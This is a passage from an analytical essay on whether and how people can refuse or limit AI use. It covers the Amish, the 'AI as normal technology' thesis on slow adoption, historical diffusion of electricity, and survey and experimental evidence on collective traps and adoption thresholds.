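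Devlin accepts that personal choices can achieve only so much. In a survey by the institute she leads, 70% of respondents felt that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible, and one pointed out that people who stop using AI still can't avoid being exposed to it. She therefore puts her hope in lawsuits, protests, letters to members of parliament and customers' spending power.

Predictions that a technology is inevitable sometimes come true. In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), Ethan Zuckerman recalls speaking at a conference called "The Internet: By 2015, It Will Be Entirely Unavoidable", and concedes that the title was right. Devlin could reply that the internet became unavoidable because banks, employers and governments moved their services online, and that each could have kept an offline option. But when thousands of organisations separately make the same decision, each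 for a good commercial reason, the result can be almost as hard to stop as a natural process. Her argument shows that people could influence how AI spreads, but not how often they would succeed.

### A right to refuse

If most people cannot easily avoid AI, someone may owe them a way to do so. A negative right to refuse AI means nobody may force a person to use it. This is fairly uncontroversial in a democracy, where a patient can refuse a pacemaker even if every doctor thinks the decision is foolish. A positive right would also oblige others to keep an alternative available. For example, a power company might have to employ people to answer the telephone, or a clinic might have to let patients keep their records out of AI systems.

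The argument for a positive right to alternatives is that the negative right to refuse AI loses its value as those alternatives disappear. Being free to refuse online banking is of little use if every branch has closed. The case is especially strong for old people. Someone of 30 who spends a month learning a new system may benefit for decades, while someone of 85 may not live long enough to save a month by using it. Old people also stand to lose shops, offices and habits built up over a lifetime.

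On this view, a refusal to use AI doesn't have to be wise to deserve respect. Democracies tolerate many odd choices that don't harm other people. An old woman who insists on talking to a clerk endangers nobody, unlike someone who refuses a vaccine and may spread disease.

A human clerk costs money, however, and other customers have to pay for her. Defenders of a right to a human alternative reply that societies already pay for many things that only some people want, and that the most vulnerable could come first if money is short. That is a good reason to keep a person at the benefits office, where people have nowhere else to go, but a much weaker reason to provide a human alternative to every chatbot.

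### Reliance on everyone else

Amish independence is limited, which matters to anyone who hopes to copy it. Amish families have many children and not enough farmland for all of them, so young people take outside jobs or start businesses (Peaceful Societies, 2017). They then compete with firms that use computers. Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking company has about 30 employees, told German that he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

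The Amish also use modern medical care, according to MIT Technology Review, although their own schools don't train surgeons. And their way of life depends on the state's tolerance. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court exempted Amish children from compulsory high school.

It is fair to reply that everybody relies on strangers for things they buy. A town without a car factory buys cars from elsewhere, and the Amish pay for surgery with money they earn from furniture. The reply works less well for what the Amish learn by watching their neighbours, because somebody has to try a technology first. Kelly's impression is that the Amish adopt new things about 50 years after everyone else, and if the whole world waited that long, there would be nobody to watch.

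Trade makes refusing a technology much easier than it would be in Restrepo's no-AI zone, whose members would have to produce everything they used. It also lets the Amish get technology adapted to their rules. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a Mennonite from a related group that also drives buggies, brought out a computer that handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no internet connection, sound or games. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the work "has not made me a popular person" (*This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, 2026), and the article raises the question of whether his machines do too much or too little.

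### Deciding for other people

A group can make it easier for its members to refuse a technology, but harder for them to disagree with the group. Kraybill has reported that more than 90% of young Amish people accept baptism, knowing what the church will ask of them. Many are probably happy to stay, but their schooling stops after the eighth grade and the church may shun a baptised member who leaves, so we can't tell from this figure how many would have chosen this life if leaving had been easy. Ems, who admires the Amish approach, also says that medicine is limited, gender roles are strict and shunning can be devastating.

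Parents who keep an AI tutor out of the house are choosing for their child, who may fall behind classmates who have one. This makes Amodei's fear of an underclass more persuasive for children than for adults who made their own choice. But parents who allow AI are also deciding for the child. Boyd notes that Snapchat, which more than half of American teenagers use daily, gives them a free AI friend, and nobody yet knows how growing up with one affects a person.

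One reasonable test for such cases is how much the child could lose and whether they could make it up later. A teenager who first uses a chatbot at 16 can probably catch up within months, but a child may die if their parents refuse an AI system that would have found a treatable tumour.

An adult patient may turn down an AI diagnosis for almost any reason, but a doctor who dislikes AI has no similar right to withhold it from patients who would want it. In the same way, a doctor who distrusts X-rays could not refuse to order one for a broken leg.

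Some refusals will therefore mean giving up large benefits, and defenders of selective use don't have to deny it. Their stronger argument is that people can accept some uses and refuse others. The Amish farmers whom Kelly met drive horses but plant genetically modified maize, because pests topple fewer of its stalks, which lets the farmers keep harvesting partly by hand.

### When refusal is compatible with abundance

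Widespread refusal to use AI need not prevent abundance, but a society has to share the gains in a way that gets money to people whether or not they use AI. For example, it could pay the money into bank accounts instead of requiring people to claim it through a chatbot.

Selective use also depends on being able to get one AI function without the others. The black-box phone and Hoover's computer were possible because someone could separate calls from texting, and spreadsheets from the internet. If a hospital offers AI-assisted scans only together with an AI counsellor, a patient who wants comfort from a person may have to give up the better scan.

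Services provided by people need enough paying customers or public funding, and economic growth would make that funding easier to find. People must also be able to change their minds about avoiding AI, so a child raised in a community without it should learn enough to live elsewhere. And those who refuse AI must leave others free to use it. A village that sets its own rules still allows this, unlike a national ban.

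## The case that adoption will be slow and partial

People who want to avoid AI may be able to keep their human doctors and clerks for decades, because most organisations change slowly. This would also delay abundance, since a hospital that still needs people for nearly everything can't become much cheaper.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed almost every kind of work but took decades to do it. They expect AI to keep improving, perhaps very fast, but argue that better AI does not change the economy until people have built products with it, learned to use them and rearranged their organisations.

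On this view, translation could become almost free within a few years while surgery still costs about as much as it does now. Someone who avoids AI would find it awkward to deal with some businesses and hardly notice a difference at others.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from the spread of those products' use. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide this spread into early use by individuals and the larger adaptation that follows. The examples below come from the slides.

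| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Shortages of computing power, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Unreliable results, and few safe ways to learn from real use |
| Early use | People making simple apps for themselves | Old habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Laws, jobs and routines that many people have to change together |

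Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors who already suspected sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

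Products also take longer to develop when testing them is dangerous. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because their makers had to show that each version worked in easy conditions before they could risk harder ones.

Other delays have little to do with safety. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, where AI systems can't read it. Some institutions delay even changes that would clearly help. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. In law, AI can help both sides of a dispute write more without making the result better or cheaper for their clients.

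The central claim is that most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so improving the system doesn't remove them. This is convincing for laws on medical liability, but less so for habits. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. Users might have taken years to change this habit themselves.

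Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI seems to be spreading faster than they think it is. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and many tried it at work or at a friend's house first. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people have to decide immediately whether to use them, and they usually decide not to. Slow adoption can therefore mean that many people have consciously turned down some use of AI, though many of them might accept it later.

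### What happened to programmers

Software engineering is a hard test for this view, because AI is especially good at it and few laws limit its use there. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a survey of more than 300 developers, most of whom had moved from writing their own code to instructing AI agents.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that engineers are still needed even though AI has taken over much of the work of writing code. Engineers also decide what to build, check the code, and answer for it if it fails. The paper cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which coding agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software.

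Simple arithmetic shows how both numbers can be true. If a task takes a share *s* of someone's time and AI cuts that time to zero, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). Studies from before coding agents found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on code, so making coding instant would raise output by between 10% and 156%. We would expect a 30% rise if coding had taken about 23% of their time.

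But this limit holds only if the rest of the job still takes people as long as it used to. If AI also halved the time spent on the remaining 77%, output would be 2.6 times its old level. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that, because once AI can make a decision, it no longer gives a company an advantage over its rivals, and the company's engineers move on to harder ones. They also think companies will want a person to be accountable for the result. That is very likely for software that runs a bank, but a company that makes phone games has less to lose from a bug and might well let AI check its own work.

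Layoff announcements are poor evidence either way. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies filing mass-layoff notices whether AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none cited AI. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts because they expected AI to do the work, and only 2% because it was already doing it.

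Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI is more likely to slow hiring than to cause dismissals, and slower hiring would not show up in the New York filings. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists that found employment of American software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After five years, that would leave about 14% fewer jobs than without AI. Some of the missing engineers may have started their own businesses, which the study did not count. Even so, a gap that size would matter a great deal to new graduates.

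### Electric motors

The comparison with electricity comes from the economic historian Paul David, who in 1990 tried to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to a website about David's paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*. The share reached about half around 1920. Devine (1983) puts it at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

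One huge engine powered all the machines in a steam-powered factory. As History News Network explains, factories therefore had many floors stacked around the engine, with drive belts all running at the same speed. An owner who replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the belts gained little. Owners saved much more when they gave machines their own motors and laid out the building to suit the order of the work. They also had to train workers differently and give them more freedom to run their machines. Few owners would tear down a working steam plant to do all that, so much of the change had to wait for new factories.

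David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the productivity gains from electricity to the years after the First World War, when American factories began to produce much more per worker while saving on buildings and equipment. Changes in the labour market and the boom of the 1920s also contributed to the rise.

An office that gives everyone a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept the old belts. David later defended his comparison of computers with electrification against critics who thought the two had little in common. AI could be adopted faster than either because, unlike them, it can help with the reorganisation. An AI system can study a company's records and propose a better way to handle insurance claims, although managers still have to agree to the change and staff have to go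 along with it. AI also runs on computers and networks that most offices already have, whereas electric power needed new wires.

### Late adoption in poorer countries

Electricity is only one case, and writers choose it partly because its benefits came slowly. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, which fits the rapid arrival of chatbots in middle-income countries. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

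A country can get a technology early and still make little use of it. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. For example, a country may have a few tractors for decades while most of its farmers still work by hand.

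If AI follows this pattern, the gap in access will close long before the gap in income does. Amodei's hope that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years would then require a sharp break with history. Vaccines show that such breaks are possible when governments and donors pay, but delivering a vaccine requires much less of a health system than adopting a new way of running hospitals.

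### Britain's long wait for higher wages

Workers may also wait a long time for higher pay after their employers adopt a technology. The economic historian Robert Allen called the best-known example "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s. In a 2009 paper, Allen compared British output per worker with wages adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
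|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the whole period, output per worker rose by about 177% and wages by about 150%, so workers eventually received most of the benefit. But 60 years is longer than a working life, so someone who started in a mill in 1790 could have grown old without seeing much of the benefit.

Allen argues that the new machines made capital more valuable. Profits took a growing share of income, and capital owners reinvested much of the money. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Britain had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

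Historians dispute how much of this happened. Gregory Clark's wage figures rise earlier and faster than the ones Allen used. Nicholas Crafts argued in 2022 that labour's share of national income changed little. In his account, real wages lagged mainly because food and other goods workers bought became more expensive relative to what they made, and because technology was still improving slowly. If Crafts is right, the early industrial revolution is weak evidence that machines can divert income from workers to owners, though it is still good evidence that ordinary living standards can improve little during a period of famous inventions.

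In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey attributes the delay to the kind of technology involved. Early textile machines, which children could tend, replaced skilled craftsmen. Later machines needed skilled adults, and new industries created jobs for mechanics, engineers and clerks. Frey distinguishes technologies that replace workers from those that make them more useful, but this distinction is hard to apply to AI, which can do either. The same model can help a junior lawyer draft a contract or let a partner draft it without a junior lawyer.

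*Power and Progress* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, argues that higher productivity raises pay when employers want more workers and those workers can bargain. Both conditions improved in Britain later in the nineteenth century, when railways and other industries were hiring and Parliament legalised trade unions and gave many working men the vote. A slow spread of AI could therefore help workers by giving them time to organise before employers stop needing them, but only if they use it. British workers took most of a century after 1780 to win these rights.

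### AI's effects so far

More than a billion people use AI, and earlier technologies took far longer to reach that many. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that adoption should be judged by how long people use AI and for what. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. It estimated that this had raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

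In both the low and high estimates, the gain is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that people produce about 25% more per hour when they use AI. At that rate, using AI for a fifth of all working hours would raise productivity by 5%, or about half a percent a year if the rise took a decade. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so both the hours and the gain per hour are probably higher now. But even if people used AI all day, a 25% gain would fall far short of abundance. A much larger gain would have to come from better AI or, as in electrified factories, from reorganising the work.

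Counts of professionals who use AI can mislead in the same way. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors were using it, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about 12% in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about ChatGPT's growth. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but they note that it had only about 200 million a year later, and they take this as a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters. The slowdown turned out to be temporary, and ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, though user counts don't measure how much work people do with it.

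The American economy as a whole shows little sign of a transformation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in non-farm businesses had risen by 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Axios reported the same month that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Part of that growth came from investment in AI, and building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone makes good use of it later.

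However, workers' share of income has fallen. According to an International Business Times report from December 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 that the share is below half. This is consistent with the argument that AI's owners will take most of the gains, but AI can explain only part of the fall, because the share had been declining for decades before people used AI chatbots.

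The clearest warning concerns young workers. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. We would expect both results if companies were keeping their staff and hiring fewer beginners.

Studies from other countries only partly agree. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no fall in the total number of people employed. A Statistics Canada study, described by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market was to blame.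 Labour laws and the mix of industries differ among the three countries, so AI could be hurting beginners in one but not in another.

### What would count for and against the view

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns readers not to change their minds because of one impressive or disappointing model. By that reasoning, the huge improvement in AI since the original essay came out in April 2025 doesn't refute its argument, but it does test it more severely. AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so if most work still changes slowly, it will be harder to attribute that to AI's limitations.

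The thresholds in this table are rough, but they would be difficult to explain away.

| Measure | Would support slow adoption | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | It stays near 2% a year into the 2030s | It stays above the roughly 3% a year of the 1995–2004 internet boom |
| Working hours | Most people use AI for a small part of the day | AI does most of the work in many ordinary firms within a few years |
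| Software | Releases keep lagging far behind the amount of code | Releases catch up, with fewer engineers |
| Medicine and law | A person still approves important decisions | Organisations drop that approval and have no more accidents than before |

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals had led by 20 points a question in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but a clear lead for AI on political questions would refute it and weaken the broader claim that people with good tools are already close to the limit in many kinds of judgement.

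The authors think their view is most likely to fail if AI learns to improve itself without much human help. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless something like this breaks the pattern, though he doubts that any single laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

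Some critics think a gradual start proves little. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier inventions. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people can. If AI can't yet do a task, a company could pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

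That might well work for a task such as processing invoices, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible when a hospital patient dies. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies can choose to keep a person responsible even when AI could do the job. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that firms which keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't. That pressure is much weaker where the law applies to every firm equally, as it does in aviation. Both sides could still be right, with slow adoption now and full automation later. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income eventually falls towards zero, but could take decades to get there.

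Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from every harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt, and they want governments to strengthen society's defences. Serious attacks could therefore come years before cheaper healthcare does, and people might turn against AI before they had gained much from it.

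## Why people may use AI they would rather do without

People may also keep using AI after they have turned against it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in daily life and education. Yet Quinnipiac also found that the share of adults who use AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who never use AI fell from 33% to 27%. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) reports that 48% of people would rather avoid AI, but 43% expect to use it, compared with 26% who don't.

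These answers don't have to conflict. Someone can enjoy a chatbot while fearing that AI will take their children's jobs, just as a commuter can like their own car and hate traffic. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future. But some people may be in a collective trap, where they use AI only because others do and would prefer that nobody had it.

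### How use spreads without approval

An employer can tell staff to use AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 38% of employed American adults use chatbots for tasks at work, which can include both people who asked for a chatbot and people whose manager insisted on one. Companies also add AI to products that people already rely on. *Imposing AI* (2025) argues that companies make these features prominent because they have invested heavily in AI and need people to use it, and then use them to justify higher subscription fees. A customer with years of files and contacts in a service will often pay more rather than switch.

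Competition can create a collective trap, unlike the order or the built-in feature, which would affect people even if nobody else used AI. Suppose a translator uses AI to work twice as fast and cuts her prices. Other translators have to follow or lose clients. Once they all use AI, none of them has an advantage, and they may earn less for work they enjoy less. Their clients benefit, however, because they pay less. Students who compete for a fixed number of university places have no customers who benefit in this way.

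Other people's choices can also remove the alternative to AI. Suppose a bank branch with 4,000 customers costs £200,000 a year to run, or £50 per customer. If 3,000 of them switch to an AI assistant, the branch costs £200 for each customer who stays. The bank adds a fee, more customers leave, and eventually the bank closes the branch. The remaining customers then have to use the assistant, although they never preferred it.

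*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a similar problem for writing, pictures and other content. As AI content gets cheaper to make, people produce more of it, and buyers struggle to find good work among the clutter. If the clutter bothers them enough, cheaper AI makes society worse off even though prices fall, and the customers who care most about quality may stop buying.

### An experiment on social media

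The best evidence for a collective trap comes from social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. Economists usually value a free app by finding out how much they would have to pay someone to give it up. That method assumes everyone else keeps using the app, so it can't detect a trap.

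The students first named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. The researchers would later draw a random offer for some of them, and it would take effect only if it was at least that much. Students had a reason to be honest, because asking for more could not raise the offer and might make them miss a deal they wanted.

Next, the students again put a price on leaving, this time assuming that the researchers had also offered to pay every other participant at their university to leave. Finally, they put a price on a shutdown for all participants, including themselves. They could either demand a payment or give up money to make the shutdown happen. The researchers told them that it would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

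The figures below come from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the same experiment.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users needed if others also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
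| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Users who said they would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Users needed $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, so being the only one without it must be worth about −$79. They stay because being on TikTok with everyone else is the smaller loss.

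Among users who wished the apps didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people mostly use alone. Only 5% wanted a world without map apps, and on average students would have had to be paid to agree to everyone losing them. General dislike of technology companies therefore can't explain the results.

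The number of students who are trapped is less certain. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for a shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. Among Instagram users, more said they would prefer a world without the app than would pay for a shutdown. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may like the apps more. Participants put the chance that the Instagram shutdown would happen at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so Bursztyn and colleagues think this doubt made the trap look smaller than it is. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together, so they have a stake in the subject.

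### Parents buying AI for their children

An AI assistant mostly doesn't connect its users to one another. If all of a student's friends leave Instagram, the student has much less to look at there, but a chatbot would work just as well if it had only one user. If people use AI they would rather do without, the reason would have to be competition or the loss of alternatives.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, ran what seems to be the only direct test so far, which looks at competition between schoolchildren. In the main experiment, 993 American parents of teenagers stated how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a premium AI model, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Each parent gave four prices, one each for if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 would receive either the subscription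 or money, depending on their answers.

ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) found that parents would pay over 60% more (about $11) when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

Roughly half of the parents also read about a study in which high school students who had learned with AI later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. Reading this made them more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but they would still pay about as much for AI as the other parents. They were also more likely to prefer that no student be allowed to use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

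Parents are more likely to pay more for a popular product because they feel pressure to keep up than because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. The researchers told another 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, and the two groups rated the product about equally good.

In the main experiment, 458 of the 993 parents wanted AI kept from all students but let their own child use it. When asked why, about 20% of these parents said they feared their child would fall behind. This was the most common reason, and other parents may have shared it without writing it down. But some said they limited or supervised the child's use, the child didn't use AI for schoolwork, or they had no control over it. Only 2% said the school required it.

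This is good evidence that parents feel pressure from other families' use of AI, but weaker evidence of a full trap. The researchers did not ask parents to put a price on shutting off AI for a whole school, and the question about a ban was hypothetical. Parents would pay about three-fifths as much for AI when 20% of other teenagers used it as when 80% did, so most of the demand did not depend on AI becoming common.

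Evidence from outside schools is more limited. TechRadar's *It's not just you* describes a YouGov survey in which 42% of British adults, including 55% of those aged 18 to 24, said they would get rid of generative AI if they could. That is easy to say in a survey, and it doesn't show whether the same people use AI or why. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

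### Adoption thresholds

An adoption threshold is the share of other people who must use a technology before a given person will use it too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed the idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people. One will riot whatever the others do, one will join if a single person is rioting, one needs two rioters, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one rioter needs two instead, one person breaks a window and nobody joins in, even though the two crowds hold almost exactly the same views.

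Something similar can happen with AI. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 20 always use AI, 20 never do, and 60 use it only if at least half the town does. Use then stays at 20% if only the first 20 are using AI to begin with, and at 80% if the 60 are already using it too. The table shows what each choice is worth to one of the 60, compared with living in a town where few people use AI.

| | Fewer than half the town uses AI | At least half the town uses AI |
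|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | −10 | −10 |
| Does not use AI | 0 | −30 |

The 60 don't use AI and get 0 when use is at 20%, but they use it and get −10 when use is at 80%. All of them would prefer to go back to 20%, but anyone who quits alone falls to −30. A company that looked only at its user numbers would think AI was four times as popular at 80%, although nobody's tastes had changed.

### How early choices shape later use

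The town's final level of AI use depends on how it starts. If employers or a free trial get 30 of the 60 to use AI at the same time, use reaches 50% and the other 30 join. Nobody then has a reason to quit, even if the trial ends.

To bring use back down, 31 of the 60 would have to quit at the same time, only one more than it took to push use up. That difference is too small to make early choices hard to reverse, but they become harder to reverse once the bank has sold its branch and the clinic has let its receptionists go. AI companies can also pay for free trials to get people started, while few organisations have the money to get thousands of people to stop together.

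People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models a society in which AI's results may improve at first as more people use it. Beyond a certain level of use, mistakes spread and fewer people can catch them. Each person still saves effort by using AI, so use stays high while the results get worse. In the model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), moderate use can benefit both the user and society, but people use more AI than is best for society because each of them counts only part of the value of preserving human skills.

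The United States as a whole may still be near a tipping point. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51% of adults did not use chatbots in February 2026 and 24% used them daily. But people tend to compare themselves with classmates or colleagues rather than with the whole country. In all but one region in the parents' experiment, more than 70% of parents reported that their teenager used AI at least occasionally. High schools may already have passed a tipping point that many retirement communities have not reached.

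Thresholds depend on how many users people think there are, and people can be badly wrong. In a field experiment in China, *Parents' Biased Beliefs and Competitive Investments in Education* (2026), parents often misjudged how much tutoring other families bought. When they learned the true figures, they changed their own purchases by over 30%. Researchers at the University of Chicago suspect that American students underreport their use of AI because they are ashamed of it, according to The Hechinger Report. If so, a college that published accurate figures might persuade more students to start using it.

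### When there is no trap

The result in the town depends on the numbers in the table. If using AI were worth +10 to the 60 instead of −10, they would use it whatever their neighbours did, and they would be better off than before. Many people who use a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or translate a letter are probably in this position.

For people to be trapped, going without AI must also leave them much worse off. If it left each of the 60 reluctant users only 5 worse off when most people used AI, they would stop using it and the town would return to 20% use, with the 20 enthusiasts free to carry on. A ban would be a cruder solution. It would leave each of the 60 reluctant users 10 better off. If the 20 people who never use AI lose just as much by going without it as the reluctant users would, a ban would also leave each of them 30 better off, for a combined gain of 1,200 across the two groups.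 But if each enthusiast gains more than 60 from AI, a ban would do more harm than good.

Tastes can change too. Someone who dreaded an AI receptionist may like it after a year. Someone else may want to keep AI because they have forgotten how to do the work themselves. Both would tell a pollster that they don't want to go back, so the pollster couldn't tell from their answers whether AI had improved their lives.

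Thresholds can also hold back AI that would help people. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models doctors who can use an AI tool to write up their notes. The tool saves each doctor who uses it time, but patients get more appointments only if enough doctors reorganise their clinics around it. A doctor who expects colleagues not to reorganise has little reason to do it alone, especially if the hospital might keep all the gains.

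*Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiation, suggests that reluctance to use AI can leave people worse off even without a threshold. People who let an AI system negotiate for them seemed to do slightly better, but many wanted to stay in control, and their groups missed a better deal. So people who hold back from AI are not always protecting something valuable.

### What a boycott can do

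The historian Rutger Bregman argues in *As a historian, I've studied the major consumer boycotts of history* that consumers can take down ChatGPT. A boycott is most likely to work against a single company, because customers can easily switch to a rival. It could force the company to change its behaviour, but customers who switch to Gemini or Claude still use as much AI as before. *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (KESQ, 2026), an article by a marketing agency, points out that people also can't cancel the AI built into services such as email, banking and maps.

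Organising people to give up AI altogether is harder. If ten of the 60 reluctant users in the town quit, use falls only to 70%, and each of the ten is worse off, going from −10 to −30, so most would probably start again. They could avoid this with a conditional pledge, in which people promise to quit only once 31 have signed, so that nobody has to quit first.

A pledge like this works best if people have no reason to break it. Students who have all left TikTok gain little by going back alone, but a student whose classmates have given up AI could use it secretly to get better grades. In a follow-up with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did, but parents in the main experiment would still pay for AI when only 20% of teenagers used it. If enough parents would rather give their child an advantage than have an AI-free class, the school would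 have to enforce the pledge, which is difficult when children do their homework at home.

A pledge also needs enough members to bring back whatever people have lost. Thirty families might keep AI out of one classroom, but a bank would want thousands of customers to commit before it reopened a branch.

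## Who limits their use of AI now, and why

Most people who hold back from AI use it for some things and not others, without joining a boycott or signing a pledge. The best count of them comes from a Deltapoll survey for *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026). Of the 2,055 UK adults polled between 12 and 15 June 2026, 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use.

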